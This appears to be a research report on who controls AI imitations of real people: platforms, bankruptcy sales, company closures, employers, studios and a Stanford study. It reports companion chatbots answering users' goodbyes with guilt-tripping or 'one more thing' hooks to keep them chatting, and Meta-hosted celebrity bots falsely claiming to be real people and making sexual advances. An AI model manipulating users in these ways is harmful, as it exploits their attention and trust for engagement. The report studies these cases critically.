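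In October 2023 police arrested John Meyer, the founder and chief executive of Forever Voices, on suspicion of trying to set fire to his apartment. 404 Media's *Users Can't Speak to Viral AI Girlfriend CarynAI* reported that CarynAI stopped working on about 23 October, leaving paying customers unable to talk to it. Marjorie said she had ended her relationship with the company.

Marjorie then sold the rights to use her twin to BanterAI, a start-up that offered AI phone calls with influencers. BanterAI's version was meant to be more friendly than romantic, but users became sexually aggressive towards it, and it played along with their fantasies. Marjorie said "what CarynAI would say back" disturbed her more than what users wrote. She closed this version in early 2024 because she felt she had lost control of it. Meanwhile, Forever Voices had kept running its own version, which The Conversation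 calls "rogue".

Marjorie had more power than most subjects. She was famous, she could read the logs, and she had a manager who dealt with the companies. With these advantages she ended one contract, signed another and shut down the second twin, but she could not prevent the sexual replies under either company or keep the first twin running after Meyer's arrest. Ending her relationship with Forever Voices did not stop the company from running a copy, because it still had the parts. She might have had a legal claim, but the copy would have stayed online until someone enforced the claim.

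The price per minute probably explains only part of this. Sexual conversations were presumably good for revenue, so Forever Voices had little financial reason to cut them short. But none of the coverage shows that it designed the twin to have them, and BanterAI's version had them too, despite its different aim. Language models tend to go along with whatever a user starts, so some of the trouble would probably have arisen under any custodian that did not work hard to prevent it. Marjorie also seems to have earned money from the conversations that distressed her, so her own interests were divided.

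### How the company gets paid

Charging by the minute gives a platform an incentive that can conflict with the subject's interests. CarynAI is a worrying example, because its subject was harmed while the platform was paid by the minute. But nobody ran the same twin for a flat fee to compare, so the case does not show that the pricing caused the harm.

Membership creates a weaker and more mixed incentive. Uare.ai charges the member, usually the subject, two credits for each chat message. Its $9.99 plan includes 2,000 credits a month, and unused credits expire. The company therefore benefits when members use little of their allowance, but once they use it up and start buying extra credits, it gains from every further message.

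Advertising could put the platform's interests in conflict with those of users as well as the subject. When Meta (2024) launched AI Studio, its chatbot-making tool, it invited Instagram creators to set up an AI "as an extension of themselves" to answer messages from followers. One suggested use was linking to the creator's favourite brands. Influencers have always promoted brands they choose, but Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising and could earn more by choosing the brands itself, much as Joan's start-up might slip a tutoring service into her answers. This report has no evidence that Meta or any other host has done this to a twin, so the conflict is only an incentive.

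Training on customers' data is different because the contracts openly permit it. HeyGen does it by default, and ElevenLabs may too. The company gains a better product to sell to everyone, while the subject gains at most a slightly better twin and may one day compete with synthetic voices trained on their own. In these cases, no one has yet traced harm to a particular subject back to this practice. The Conversation points out that users contribute data too. A fan who confides in a twin may think the exchange is private, but the company logs it and can use it for training.

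### Companion apps and the long goodbye

The best evidence of harm concerns the pressure to keep users talking, and it comes from companion apps, a comparable case. These apps offer chatbots that act as friends or partners, mostly invented characters. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how these chatbots respond when the user says goodbye.

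Users said goodbye in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations on Cleverbot, an old general-purpose chatbot, and in 11.5% of 20,810 on Flourish, a wellness app. Goodbyes were more common in longer conversations, so the people who say goodbye tend to be the most involved.

For the main audit, the researchers had GPT-4o play a user on six apps. It exchanged four pairs of messages with each app's chatbot, then sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The team collected 200 replies from each app, and two people classified them. They counted a reply as manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel guilty for leaving, tempted the user with a reason to stay, ignored the goodbye or described physically holding the user back.

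| App | Manipulative replies out of 200 | Carried advertising |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 (59.0%) | Yes |
| Talkie | 114 (57.0%) | Yes |
| Replika | 62 (31.0%) | No |
| Character.ai | 53 (26.5%) | No |
| Chai | 27 (13.5%) | Yes |
| Flourish | 0 | No |

Across all the apps tested, including Flourish, 31.2% of replies to scripted farewells were manipulative. The paper's abstract reports 37% of "1,200 real farewells", but that average (37.4%) leaves out Flourish, and only the apps' replies were real. If people say goodbye on the other five apps about as often as they do on Cleverbot and Flourish, roughly 4% to 9% of all conversations would include a manipulative reply, which is still a very large number on apps with millions of users.

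De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the companies' business models explain the behaviour, because advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases all reward longer use. Flourish fits this explanation, since it is a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated social purpose) and sold no premium extras. But it is only one app, and it differs from the others in many ways. Chai carried advertising and had the lowest rate of the five, so advertising does not explain the pattern very well. The audit also does not show whether anyone designed these replies. A chatbot playing a clingy romantic character may produce them because such characters talk that way in fiction.

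An experiment then tested whether the replies keep people in the chat. In it, 1,161 American adults talked for 15 minutes to Jessie, a chatbot built on GPT-4, and then said goodbye. Jessie answered with one of six messages chosen at random, and participants could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. Those who got a plain goodbye stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 further messages. Those told "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.60. Even the least effective of the other messages, in which Jessie begged them not to leave and said it existed only for them, kept people for 42 seconds.

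In the statistical analysis, curiosity and anger explained the extra messages, but enjoyment did not. Among 250 participants who kept writing after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and many did so politely. One told Jessie, "You take care of yourself too." Another was blunter, writing, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

The curiosity effect would very likely work for an AI twin as well, since it needs only an unfinished thought, but it could be larger or smaller than it was with Jessie. A pupil who is fond of Joan may find it harder to walk away from her than from Jessie, while one who has finished the homework may close the laptop. Jessie imitated nobody, and the extra time amounted to a minute or so after a single conversation with a stranger. The experiments also tested adults, and Joan's users are teenagers.

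In a final experiment, manipulative farewells made people more likely to say that they would abandon the app and speak badly of it. When the chatbot is a twin, people will direct some of that resentment at the person it imitates, which could not happen with Jessie. If Joan's twin pleads with a fifteen-year-old to stay up and chat, the parents will complain about Joan.

### Personas made without permission

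A platform can also profit from imitating people who never became its customers. Before CarynAI, Forever Voices sold conversations by the minute with chatbots of Steve Jobs, Taylor Swift and Donald Trump, as Fortune reported at the time. Jobs, at least, could not have agreed to this, because he died in 2011.

Meta is the clearest case. In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's apps had hosted dozens of flirtatious chatbots that used the names and likenesses of celebrities, including Taylor Swift, Scarlett Johansson, Anne Hathaway and Selena Gomez, without their permission. Users had made many of them with Meta's tool, but a Meta employee had made at least three, including two of Swift. The chatbots often insisted that they were the real celebrities and made sexual advances. Meta deleted about a dozen shortly before Reuters published its story.

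This is evidence of harm as well as an incentive, although the imitations were built from public material about famous people and may resemble their subjects only loosely. The celebrities had no account, settings page or contract. Their protection depended on Meta enforcing its own rules, and Meta acted on those dozen chatbots only when a news agency was about to write about them. Someone less famous would find it harder to get press attention.

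### What platforms do well

A careful platform can prevent much of this through checks that nobody performs when a model runs on a private laptop. Delphi (2024) says that its staff manually verify everyone who signs up to create a twin, and that each customer must send a photograph of themselves holding an identity document. Customers may make a twin only of themselves or of someone who has given explicit permission. Uare.ai requires proof of identity for its paid plans. HeyGen bans avatars and voice clones of children, and its human moderators can review content.

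These are the companies' own descriptions. They promise less in their contracts, which let them decide when to moderate content on the subject's behalf. ElevenLabs reserves the right to remove content but disclaims any duty to monitor it. HeyGen warns that its automated checks do not establish that every voice is authorised, and it may not reply to someone who appeals against one of its decisions.

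Upkeep is a more reliable advantage. A platform maintains models for thousands of customers at once, while subjects who hold their own models must do that work themselves. Uare.ai also says it encrypts each member's data and pays outsiders to test its defences.

Using a platform is also cheap. On Uare.ai's $9.99 plan, a message costs the member about one cent. Each reply from the Illinois twin cost nearly four times as much in fees to Google alone. A platform may be the only arrangement a retired teacher can manage if she wants pupils to be able to ask about titration in the evening.

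Platforms also have some commercial reason to behave well, since customers who feel manipulated may leave. But this pressure is stronger against some tactics than others. In experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, people objected most to needy and coercive goodbyes, but a goodbye that promised one more thing kept them talking longest.

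## What happens to the model when the company holding it fails, closes or is sold?

The start-up that holds Joan's twin may not last as long as the school wants to use the twin. It could sell itself, close the service while it can still pay its debts, or become insolvent, meaning that it cannot pay them. These events often overlap, because an insolvent company may look for a buyer, which may then close the service.

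In a voluntary closure, the company chooses how much notice to give, what customers can export and when to wipe its servers. The twin stops answering pupils when the company switches it off, but the adapter and the retrieval store are files that remain until someone deletes them. In an acquisition, the twin may keep running with no visible change. If the buyer takes the company's shares, the start-up formally remains the custodian and its contract with the school continues, but someone else now directs the company. If the buyer takes only selected assets, it may get the adapter without taking on everything the start-up promised. In an insolvency, creditors have the first claim on whatever the company owns, and a court usually supervises what happens to those assets. The rented servers still have to be paid for during this time. If nobody pays, the twin goes offline, and the hosting company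 will eventually delete the files under its own terms.

### How a bankrupt company sells personal data

US bankruptcy law has specific rules about selling customers' data. If Joan's start-up were American, a sale would go roughly as follows:

1. The company files a petition. Under Chapter 11 of the Bankruptcy Code it normally keeps operating while it reorganises or sells itself. Under Chapter 7 a trustee sells what it has and closes it.
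2. Everything the company owns goes into a pool called the estate, and creditors have to stop collecting their debts separately.
3. The company asks the court for permission to sell assets under section 363 of the Code, often through an auction. The buyer can take them free of earlier debts and claims.
4. If the company's privacy policy forbids passing personal information to outsiders, and the sale would break that policy, a consumer privacy ombudsman has to examine it. This is an independent expert who reports to the court on the risks to customers.
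5. The judge considers the report and decides whether to allow the sale, and on what conditions. The judge cannot approve it if someone has shown that it would break another law.

The Jimerson Firm (2026) points out that none of this bans selling data. If a company has a strict privacy policy, the sale will be reviewed, but customers cannot veto it.

Congress created the ombudsman in 2005 because of Toysmart, an online toy shop that failed in 2000. Toysmart had collected children's names and birthdays under a policy that it would never share them, then tried to sell them to the highest bidder. The Federal Trade Commission sued, and agreed to a settlement that allowed a sale only to a buyer in the same line of business that would follow Toysmart's policy.

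*Data Privacy in Bankruptcy* (2025), a note in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that the ombudsman has not worked well. Ombudsmen cannot request their own appointment, and the companies and creditors who could request one have reasons not to, since the fee comes out of the estate. Many ombudsmen's reports copy long passages from earlier ones and recommend the Toysmart conditions again. In cases from 2005 to mid-2020, the median ombudsman worked about 30 hours and charged $13,876. Buyers resist stronger recommendations. When the bookseller Borders failed, its ombudsman suggested that Barnes & Noble get customers' consent before receiving certain data. Barnes & Noble replied that this "would destroy the value of the transaction", because hardly anyone would answer an email from a defunct bookshop.

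Joan might not get this much protection. The Code's definition of personally identifiable information covers what individuals give a company when obtaining a product or service mainly for personal, family or household use, but Joan gave the start-up her letters so that a school could have a chatbot. The pupils' former classmates and Joan's old colleagues, whose words also appear in the letters, did not give the start-up anything.

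Joan's better protection may be in the licence she signed. Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) explains that courts have sometimes refused to let a bankrupt company transfer a non-exclusive licence of intellectual property without the licensor's consent. In some parts of the United States, the company may also need that consent to keep the licence. If Joan retained the copyright in her letters and licensed them to the start-up, she might be able to stop a buyer from using the retrieval store. The AI company that supplied the base model might have a similar power over its own licence. But a company can avoid the problem by having its customers agree in advance to a transferable licence, as ElevenLabs does. Morgan Lewis found almost no bankruptcy cases that would guide a judge on AI assets, so the argument about Joan's letters is untested.

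### 23andMe and the limits of consent

The best-documented sale of sensitive personal data in bankruptcy involved DNA, so it is a comparable case rather than evidence about AI twins. The testing company 23andMe filed for Chapter 11 in March 2025, partly because of legal claims over a 2023 breach that exposed the data of about 7 million customers. The company wanted to hire its own "customer data representative" to check the sale. Claims Journal's *23andMe Will Have Court-Appointed Overseer for Genetic Data in Bankruptcy* (2025) reported that more than 25 states objected that this person would just "tell this court everything is fine". The parties then agreed to an independent ombudsman, the law professor Neil Richards.

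Seven bidders took part in the auction of 23andMe. The drug company Regeneron won with a bid of $256 million, but TTAM Research Institute, a non-profit that 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki had just set up, later offered $305 million, and Regeneron did not raise its bid. More than 30 states initially objected to the sale, and five of them (California, Kentucky, Tennessee, Texas and Utah) opposed it to the end. Judge Brian Walsh of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri approved the sale on 27 June 2025 (*In re 23andMe Holding Co.*).

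Much of the dispute was about consent. Richards recommended that 23andMe get each customer's consent before transferring their data, or that TTAM hold the data without using it until each customer agreed. He could not be certain that the sale kept 23andMe's privacy promises. On its website, 23andMe repeatedly told customers that they controlled their genetic data, but in every version of its privacy statement since 2007 it had warned that a sale might include personal information. Walsh ruled that only the formal policy in force on the day 23andMe filed for bankruptcy mattered for the ombudsman rule. He accepted that this lets a company loosen its policy shortly before going bankrupt. But he rejected 23andMe's argument that a permissive policy also freed it from state law, so legislators can still prevent sales that a privacy policy allows.

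The five states had laws requiring separate consent before a testing company passed genetic data to someone else. 23andMe planned to move its business into a new subsidiary and then sell the subsidiary to TTAM. Walsh held that moving the data to a subsidiary did not count as passing it to someone else, and that the state laws did not cover a change in the subsidiary's ownership. If he had insisted on consent, 23andMe could have used a reorganisation plan to make TTAM the owner of the existing company without moving any data. That route would have cost perhaps $20 million more and would not have included the extra privacy terms TTAM had offered.

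The Texas law went further and gave people a property right in their DNA results, with exclusive control over their use and disclosure. Jurcys and co-authors want a similar right for the data in a twin, but the Texas law did not stop the sale. Walsh reasoned that customers have to exercise their control by doing something, such as deleting their accounts, and that 23andMe was selling only its own interest in the data. By the same reasoning, Joan would still own her letters while a new company held the copy and ran the twin.

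As conditions of the sale, TTAM agreed to keep 23andMe's privacy policy, always let customers delete their data or leave research programmes, and limit later sales. It also agreed not to share personal data with insurers and to obey privacy laws even where they might exempt it as a non-profit. It planned an independent privacy board and offered two years of identity-theft monitoring. Customers received notice of the sale, and about 1.9 million had deleted their accounts by the June hearing.

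Walsh declined to add some of Richards' other proposals. One would have required TTAM to use the data only in ways consistent with customers' best interests, and Walsh said he had no power to set up a way to interpret and enforce such a duty. Others would have let relatives delete a dead customer's data and ended research consent at death unless the customer had chosen to donate. Walsh thought these might be sensible but had too little evidence about the company's existing practice to impose them.

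These customers were relatively lucky, because a wealthy founder wanted to run the same business with the same staff and dozens of state governments sent lawyers. The only other bankruptcy sale of genetic data that Walsh knew of, by the testing company Invitae in 2024, drew no privacy objection, and nobody asked for an ombudsman. The failure of a small company that makes twins would probably attract about as little attention as Invitae's did.

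### StoryFile and the recordings of the dead

StoryFile comes closer to an AI twin. The Los Angeles company, founded in 2017, films people answering questions about their lives, and its software searches the clips for an answer to a viewer's question. Joan's twin, by contrast, composes new sentences. Some of StoryFile's subjects have died, including the actor Ed Asner, whose StoryFile appeared at his memorial, dot.LA reported.

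StoryFile filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 5 May 2024, declaring $1.5 million in assets and $10.5 million in liabilities. It had grown quickly in 2021 and 2022 on money from the founders' friends and family, according to Westfair Online, and its interim chief executive, James Fong, told the court it had "continued to hemorrhage cash". It owed $150,000 in refunds. It also owed $1.25 million to Key 7 Investment Company of Alabama, which had sued it that February and claimed nearly $2 million. Key 7 was a secured creditor, meaning it had a claim on particular assets if StoryFile did not pay.

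Fong hoped that StoryFile would reorganise and survive, but by September the company was planning to sell virtually everything. Lever (2024) reported in *US Trustee Challenges AI Video Co. StoryFile's Sale Plans* that the US Trustee's Office, the part of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcies, had asked the judge to reject the proposed bidding rules. On 14 February 2025, StoryFile (2025) announced that Key 7 had acquired its assets.

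The family of someone who had recorded a StoryFile therefore had a new custodian for the recording, Key 7, which acquired it because it had lent StoryFile money. Secured creditors often acquire a failed company's assets, since they can usually bid the debt they are owed instead of cash. Key 7 had presumably judged StoryFile as an investment, and nothing suggests that it had ever expected to look after recordings of people who had died.

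Its announcement promised new products and a new brand, and mentioned that StoryFile's installation at the National World War II Museum in New Orleans was still running. It gave no assurance about recordings that families had commissioned, and it is unclear what became of them. A widow with a login has much less to bargain with than a museum, which has a contract, a legal department and visitors who would notice if the installation stopped working. She may be the only person who would notice if her recording became unavailable.

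Alt, a Japanese company, held AI models that imitated particular people. In October 2024 it announced a digital clone of the politician Takuya Hirai, in *オルツ、デジタル社会推進本部 平井卓也前衆議院議員のパーソナルAI／デジタルクローンを制作* (2024), and it joined the Tokyo stock market the same month. By July 2025 it had filed for court protection with debts of about ¥2.4 billion and was seeking a sponsor to take over its operations, The Japan Times reported. It had falsified its accounts by inventing about ¥11 billion of sales, so the people it had cloned had little chance of foreseeing its failure. A court convicted two former executives in May 2026 and fined the company ¥300 million, according to Jiji Press' *Ex-Execs of AI Developer Alt Found Guilty over Window-Dressing*.

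### Buyers who do not want the service

A solvent buyer can be just as disruptive. Meta bought PlayHT, a voice-cloning company, in July 2025, and the service shut down on 31 December. Customers lost their voice clones and had no direct way to move them, according to ElevenLabs' *Top 7 PlayHT alternatives in 2026*. ElevenLabs wanted to win those customers, so it had a reason to emphasize their losses. Meta was also recruiting heavily from rival AI firms when it bought PlayHT, and Biometric Update suggested then that it might be less interested in using the company's product than in absorbing the company.

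If Joan's twin used PlayHT for its voice, it would have lost that voice at the new year, even though her start-up was healthy and she had no dispute with anyone. The start-up could clone her voice again elsewhere if it still had the recordings.

### Closing with notice

On 24 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, its app for making and sharing AI videos, although it could afford to keep running it. Michigan Public's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) reported that the app had gone viral the previous autumn and alarmed Hollywood. Sora let people store their own likeness for use in generated videos, a feature OpenAI first called "cameo" and later renamed "Characters". A stored likeness includes only the face and voice of a twin, without the person's knowledge or opinions.

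The Sora app shut on 26 April, and OpenAI set 24 September as the end date for the service that let other software use Sora. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* explained how users could export what they had made. The company promised to email them if it offered a final export window, and then to permanently delete "any data associated with your use of Sora". This presumably includes stored likenesses, but OpenAI did not mention them separately, give a date for the deletion or say whether anyone could export the likeness itself. While Sora was running, people could withdraw permission to use their likeness and remove videos containing it. Closing the app removed those controls, but videos that other users had already downloaded stayed on their devices.

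Most of the other evidence on closures comes from companion apps, which usually did not imitate real people. Dot, a chatbot from New Computer, closed because its two founders wanted different things. They announced this on 5 September 2025 and kept the app online until 5 October so that users could request their data, according to *Dot by New Computer is shutting down* (Karlson, 2025), an article on a competing app's site. *AI Companion App Shuts Down Amid Controversy* (Wilkins) reported that the founders acknowledged many users would lose "a friend, confidante, and companion" and wanted to give them time to say goodbye. Users of Soulmate, a similar app, had only a week, according to *Lonely Redditors Heartbroken When AI “Soulmate” App Suddenly Shuts Down* (Al-Sibai).

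Moemate's closure was worse, with users losing their chat logs, custom characters and voice clones. It went offline on 11 February 2025 because its computing costs exceeded its revenue, according to the Robo Rhythms blog post *What Happened to Moemate AI and the Best Replacements Now*. Only recent subscribers got refunds. An orderly closure presumably depends partly on having enough money left to pay for the last month.

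Governments can also force a closure. On 15 July 2026, new Chinese rules took effect against AI services that encourage emotional dependence, and two large chatbot apps, Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao, dropped their custom companions. Qwen shut them down at once, while Doubao gave users three months to move theirs to its sister app, Maoxiang, before deleting them, according to Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners*. One user, surnamed Chen, had built her companion to imitate a former boyfriend, using details of his life and recordings of his voice, and had exchanged more than 35,000 messages with it.

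Chen was grief-stricken when the platform closed. Her former boyfriend might have been relieved, if he knew about the imitation. Nothing in the story suggests that he had agreed to it, and the best outcome for him was prompt deletion with no export. But Chen moved the data to Maoxiang and paid another platform for a new imitation of him. A long export period protects users who are attached to a twin, and it also helps them rebuild one that its subject never wanted.

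| Service | What users stood to lose | Time they had |
|---|---|---|
| Soulmate | A companion | One week |
| Dot | A companion and its memories | 30 days |
| Sora app | Videos and stored likenesses | 33 days from the announcement, with exports continuing after the app closed |
| Doubao | Custom agents, some of them based on real people | Three months to move them |
| Workplace, Meta's office messaging service | Messages and files | Nine months to read and download after normal use ended |

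Business customers of Meta's Workplace had the longest time before losing access to their data, according to *Workplace is closing in 2026*. Because Meta is rich and these customers were businesses, its timetable is a poor guide to what a failing start-up would manage. But it shows that a company can technically keep old data readable for most of a year.

### Safeguards to arrange in advance

Companies in these cases routinely used only two safeguards, notice and export, and their value depends on what the export contains. Joan could not run her twin elsewhere from chat logs alone, and an adapter would not work without the right base model.

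Deletion at the subject's request has also been tried. The 23andMe sale preserved customers' right to delete their data, and roughly one in eight used it before the hearing, though people who had lost their passwords or died could not. Automatic deletion on insolvency is so far only a proposal for digital twins, and an American court might not enforce it, since Section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code lets a bankrupt company sell property despite terms that would forfeit it on insolvency. Joan would do better with a licence that expires every summer unless she renews it and that requires the start-up to delete the files on expiry, because neither term depends on the start-up's finances. Deletion is also the wrong default for some people. Families with StoryFile recordings would presumably have wanted them back before anyone wiped them.

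Escrow would meet that need. The start-up would regularly deposit a copy of the twin with an independent company, which would release it to Joan or the school if the service stopped for, say, thirty days. Business customers have used escrow for decades to make sure they can get a supplier's source code if the supplier fails, but none of the cases above shows any sign of it. A useful deposit for Joan would include the adapter, the retrieval store, the instructions, the voice model if its maker allows it, and a record of the exact base model these parts need. Someone has to test the copy from time to time, since an old or incomplete one may not run. The deposit also adds another copy of the twin that could be stolen.

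A contract could instead name a successor custodian. Doubao did something like this when it sent users to Maoxiang (Fortune, 2026), but ByteDance owns both apps, and users who moved complained about advertisements and characters that no longer seemed the same. The Toysmart settlement specified only what kind of buyer was acceptable. Naming a particular successor in advance is still only a proposal, and creditors would probably object to giving away something a bidder would pay for. For Joan, the obvious candidate is the school, which could keep its own copy from the start so nobody has to transfer it in a crisis. The old custodian must also delete its copy, or the subject ends up with two twins, as Caryn Marjorie did when she changed companies.

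All of this costs money when the company has least. A wind-down fund, set aside in advance, would pay for keeping the twin online, answering export requests and wiping the servers afterwards. None of these companies appears to have had one. At the Illinois twin's cost of 3.9 cents a reply, the computing for 2,000 replies a month would come to $234 over three months. Paying an engineer to stay for those months would cost far more. The start-up would also have to keep the money in a trust or with the escrow company, because creditors could claim anything in the start-up's own account.

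## What happens when an employer, studio, agent or research group holds the model?

Joan's old school ordered her twin, pays for it and decides what pupils may use it for. Many twins begin this way, when an organisation wants to imitate a particular person and asks them to cooperate. Someone who refuses an employer or a studio may lose work, whereas a customer who leaves a platform loses only a subscription. Research groups have less power over their volunteers. All of these organisations may keep the twin after the relationship ends, which is often when employers want to use it.

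### Employees who have left

In April 2026 a gaming company in Shandong, in eastern China, made the news for replacing a departed human resources specialist with an AI imitation trained on her chat logs, documents and working habits. The imitation answers routine questions, drafts meeting invitations and produces spreadsheets, according to City News Service's *The Employee Quit But Her AI Clone Didn't* (2026). A colleague called it "a bit dumb". The employee had agreed to the project and apparently found it "kind of fun".

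Nearly a year after video editor Li Yao resigned, former colleagues told her that advertisements played in internal meetings still featured her voice. She had worked on several voice-over projects, and the company was using an AI copy of her voice in new products (Luo, Tang and Han, 2026, *When Employees Leave, Their AI Clones Carry on Working*, Caixin). The copy imitated only her voice, while the Shandong system was meant to do a whole job.

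Caixin's *When Employees Leave, Their AI Clones Carry on Working* (2026) reports that companies want this continuity, and that training an AI replacement has become an unspoken part of the job for many workers. The tools are easy to make. Zhou Tianyi, a 24-year-old engineer in Shanghai, wrote colleague.skill, a popular open-source tool, in four hours, Caixin reported.

An anonymous Reddit post, retold in Bored Panda's *AI Clone Replaces Employee*, describes a harsher case. The writer recorded training videos, then found that the company had used them to make an AI instructor with the writer's face and voice. The company cut the writer's job and made severance pay conditional on signing over likeness rights. Nobody has verified the story, so it is only a lead, but it suggests that an employer has unusual bargaining power when negotiating severance.

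Ownership of the material depends on the country and the contract. British and American copyright law normally gives employers the copyright in what employees write as part of their job. In China, the employee usually keeps the copyright in ordinary written work, while the employer has priority in using it for its business.

Emails and chat logs are also personal data, so copyright alone doesn't settle the matter. Meng Zedong, a Beijing lawyer quoted in *Digital avatars spark debates over human rights, ethics and job security* (Chen, 2026), considers it an abuse to collect someone's work records, emails and documents without consent. European data rights apply at work too, and regulators there doubt that employees can consent freely when refusing might damage their careers. China protects voices separately. In 2024 the Beijing Internet Court ruled for a voice artist whose recordings a company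 had passed on for AI training. The company's copyright in the recordings did not give it the right to let others clone the voice. Li Yao might have a similar claim.

Owning an employee's documents also does not settle who may keep that employee's way of working. English courts let departing employees take their general skill and knowledge to a new job, but not their old employer's trade secrets. This rule developed when employers could not keep a copy of the skill. A company that trains an adapter on ten years of an employee's emails would probably own the resulting file, but it is unclear whether the employee could stop the company from using it.

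### What Maya agreed to

*Cognitive Digital Twins* uses an invented case to work out what rules a workplace twin needs. Maya, a designer who leads a team, gets a product that builds a twin from her emails, meeting transcripts, calendar and past decisions. At first the twin drafts replies. Later it gives feedback on designs and attends minor meetings in her place. Her managers like the faster responses, but the twin also accepts deadlines Maya would have questioned and softens objections she would have stated directly. One reason could be that people write work emails under time pressure to colleagues who have power over them, so a twin trained on those emails may be more agreeable than the person it imitates.

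The paper proposes layered consent, meaning separate permission for each thing a custodian might do. It lists seven layers: collecting data, modelling the person's thinking, running simulations, intervening in the person's life, acting on the person's behalf, sharing with third parties and any secondary use. Maya could let the twin draft messages but not send them, attend meetings but not commit her to deadlines, or read work documents but not private messages.

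Purpose binding is meant to hold the custodian to those choices. Suppose Maya's employer gets her permission to use her emails for drafting replies. The system tags the emails with that purpose, and its access controls reject requests to use them for anything else. If the personnel department later asks the twin whether Maya is likely to resign or join a union, the system rejects and logs the request. To go ahead, the department would need a review and new consent from Maya. Contracts would impose the same limits on outside suppliers.

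This would be much better than a single tick box, but the employer would still run the access controls and could change the tags. The paper therefore recommends independent review for high-risk uses, including employment. It also recommends that workers be able to refuse a twin without losing work. That would be hard to enforce, because a manager can promote a colleague whose twin answers at midnight and give some other reason.

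It is harder to settle what happens to the twin when Maya leaves. The paper would let her deactivate an unwanted or outdated twin, but only subject to "third-party rights". An employer that owns the copyright in her work documents would surely claim such a right. Maya would be safer with a clause, agreed before anyone builds the twin, that ends its use on her last day.

### Studios and replica clauses

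Actors have gone furthest in negotiating such clauses. SAG-AFTRA, the American screen actors' union, won rules on digital replicas in its 2023 film and television contract, which ran until 30 June 2026. These replicas reproduce an actor's face, body or voice, but they aren't expected to reproduce the actor's opinions.

The contract treated replicas differently according to how the studio made them. If the actor took part, usually by being scanned for a particular production, the studio had to give 48 hours' notice and get consent to a reasonably specific description of the use. It then paid the actor for the days they would have worked in person, which removed much of the financial reason for using the replica instead. Using the replica in another production required new consent and a new negotiation over pay. If the studio built the replica from existing footage, without the actor, it also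 needed consent, but the two sides negotiated the fee without a guaranteed number of paid days. Editing that left a performance substantially as recorded did not need consent.

SAG-AFTRA's 2025 video game contract added a right for performers to suspend their consent to new replica material during a strike, which few subjects of AI twins can do. The company therefore cannot replace striking performers with their own replicas.

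California's AB 2602 gives some protection to performers without a union. Perkins Coie, a law firm, describes it as a response to the fear among SAG-AFTRA and Hollywood performers that replicas would replace work done in person. As enacted in the California Legislature's *Labor Code section 927*, it makes a replica clause in a contract for personal or professional services unenforceable only if all three of these conditions hold:

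1. The clause allows a digital replica of the person's voice or likeness to do work that the person would otherwise have done in person.
2. The clause lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. A vague clause still passes if the uses fit the rest of the contract and the fundamental character of the original recording.
3. The person had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica rights, with the commercial terms set out clearly in a signed or initialled document, nor a union whose collective agreement expressly covers replicas.

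The law applies to new replica performances recorded from 1 January 2025, and the rest of the contract stands. A clause is unenforceable only if all three conditions hold, so it can survive if it is specific or if a lawyer negotiated it for the performer. An earlier draft demanded more detail, requiring a clause to "clearly define and detail all of the proposed uses", according to the committee analysis in California Assembly's *AB 2602*. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the big studios, opposed the bill unless legislators amended it.

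Proskauer's *California Enacts Generative AI Law Addressing Digital Replicas of Performers* suggests that the law could cover video games, advertisements and text-to-speech services as well as films. But the law would not cover most workplace twins, because a replica must be a highly realistic, readily identifiable voice or visual likeness. Neither the Shandong chatbot nor a text-only Joan would count. The law's first condition may exclude work that no human would have done in person, such as recording a separate greeting for each of 50,000 customers. A severance agreement like the one in the Reddit story might fall outside the law because it ends someone's services instead of arranging for them.

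### Agents, vaults and registries

Performers can also keep the replica with someone who works for them. Creative Artists Agency, one of Hollywood's largest talent agencies, offers its clients a vault for their face and body scans and voice recordings. Clients are meant to own the files, and studios are meant to ask for access. This should give an actor more control than leaving a separate scan with every studio, although a studio that has received a copy may still have it when filming ends.

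In autumn 2026 the Australian footballer Cristian Volpato licensed his "digital twin" to Callandor, a Los Angeles start-up that runs a licensing registry (Blake, 2026, *AI Twin Laws Reshape Athlete Likeness Rights*). The licence covers his likeness, voice, movement patterns and performance data. Volpato sets his permissions in advance. A brand checks its proposed campaign against them and, if the campaign fits, can use his replica without negotiating with his management. He gives up some control over individual deals so that he can make many more. Callandor is still testing this licensing model through pilot campaigns with two others, Jorginho and Poole.

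A registry works only as well as the permissions people give it. Volpato might allow "sports drinks" and later discover that a brand he approved also makes an alcoholic drink. An ordinary agent would probably have asked him first.

Payment per licence makes this worse, because the agent earns nothing by turning a campaign down. Hollywood agents customarily take 10%. At that rate, an agent earns $5,000 from a betting advertisement that pays a player $50,000. If the advertisement also costs the player $200,000 in later endorsements, an agent who handles those deals loses $20,000 in commission and has a good reason to advise against it. A registry that handles only replica licences would keep its fee and might lose nothing. Neither the agent nor the registry would share the player's embarrassment. Blake does not report how Callandor charges, so Callandor may not have this incentive.

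Athletes can also get help from a union. After the players' union complained, the Australian Football League reportedly told its betting partner, Sportsbet, to stop using AI-generated images of players without their consent.

### A thousand people at Stanford

The best-documented holder of AI twins is a university. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues built twins of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer spoke with each person for two hours, starting with their life story. It followed a script that sociologists had written for another project and added its own follow-up questions. The transcripts averaged 6,491 words. Each time a twin is used, the person's whole transcript goes into a language model's prompt.

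The researchers then asked the participants and their twins 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour. People do not always give the same answer twice, so the participants took the survey again two weeks later. They matched their own earlier answers 81.25% of the time, and the twins matched those answers 68.85% of the time. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the study's best-known result:

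68.85 / 81.25 ≈ 0.85

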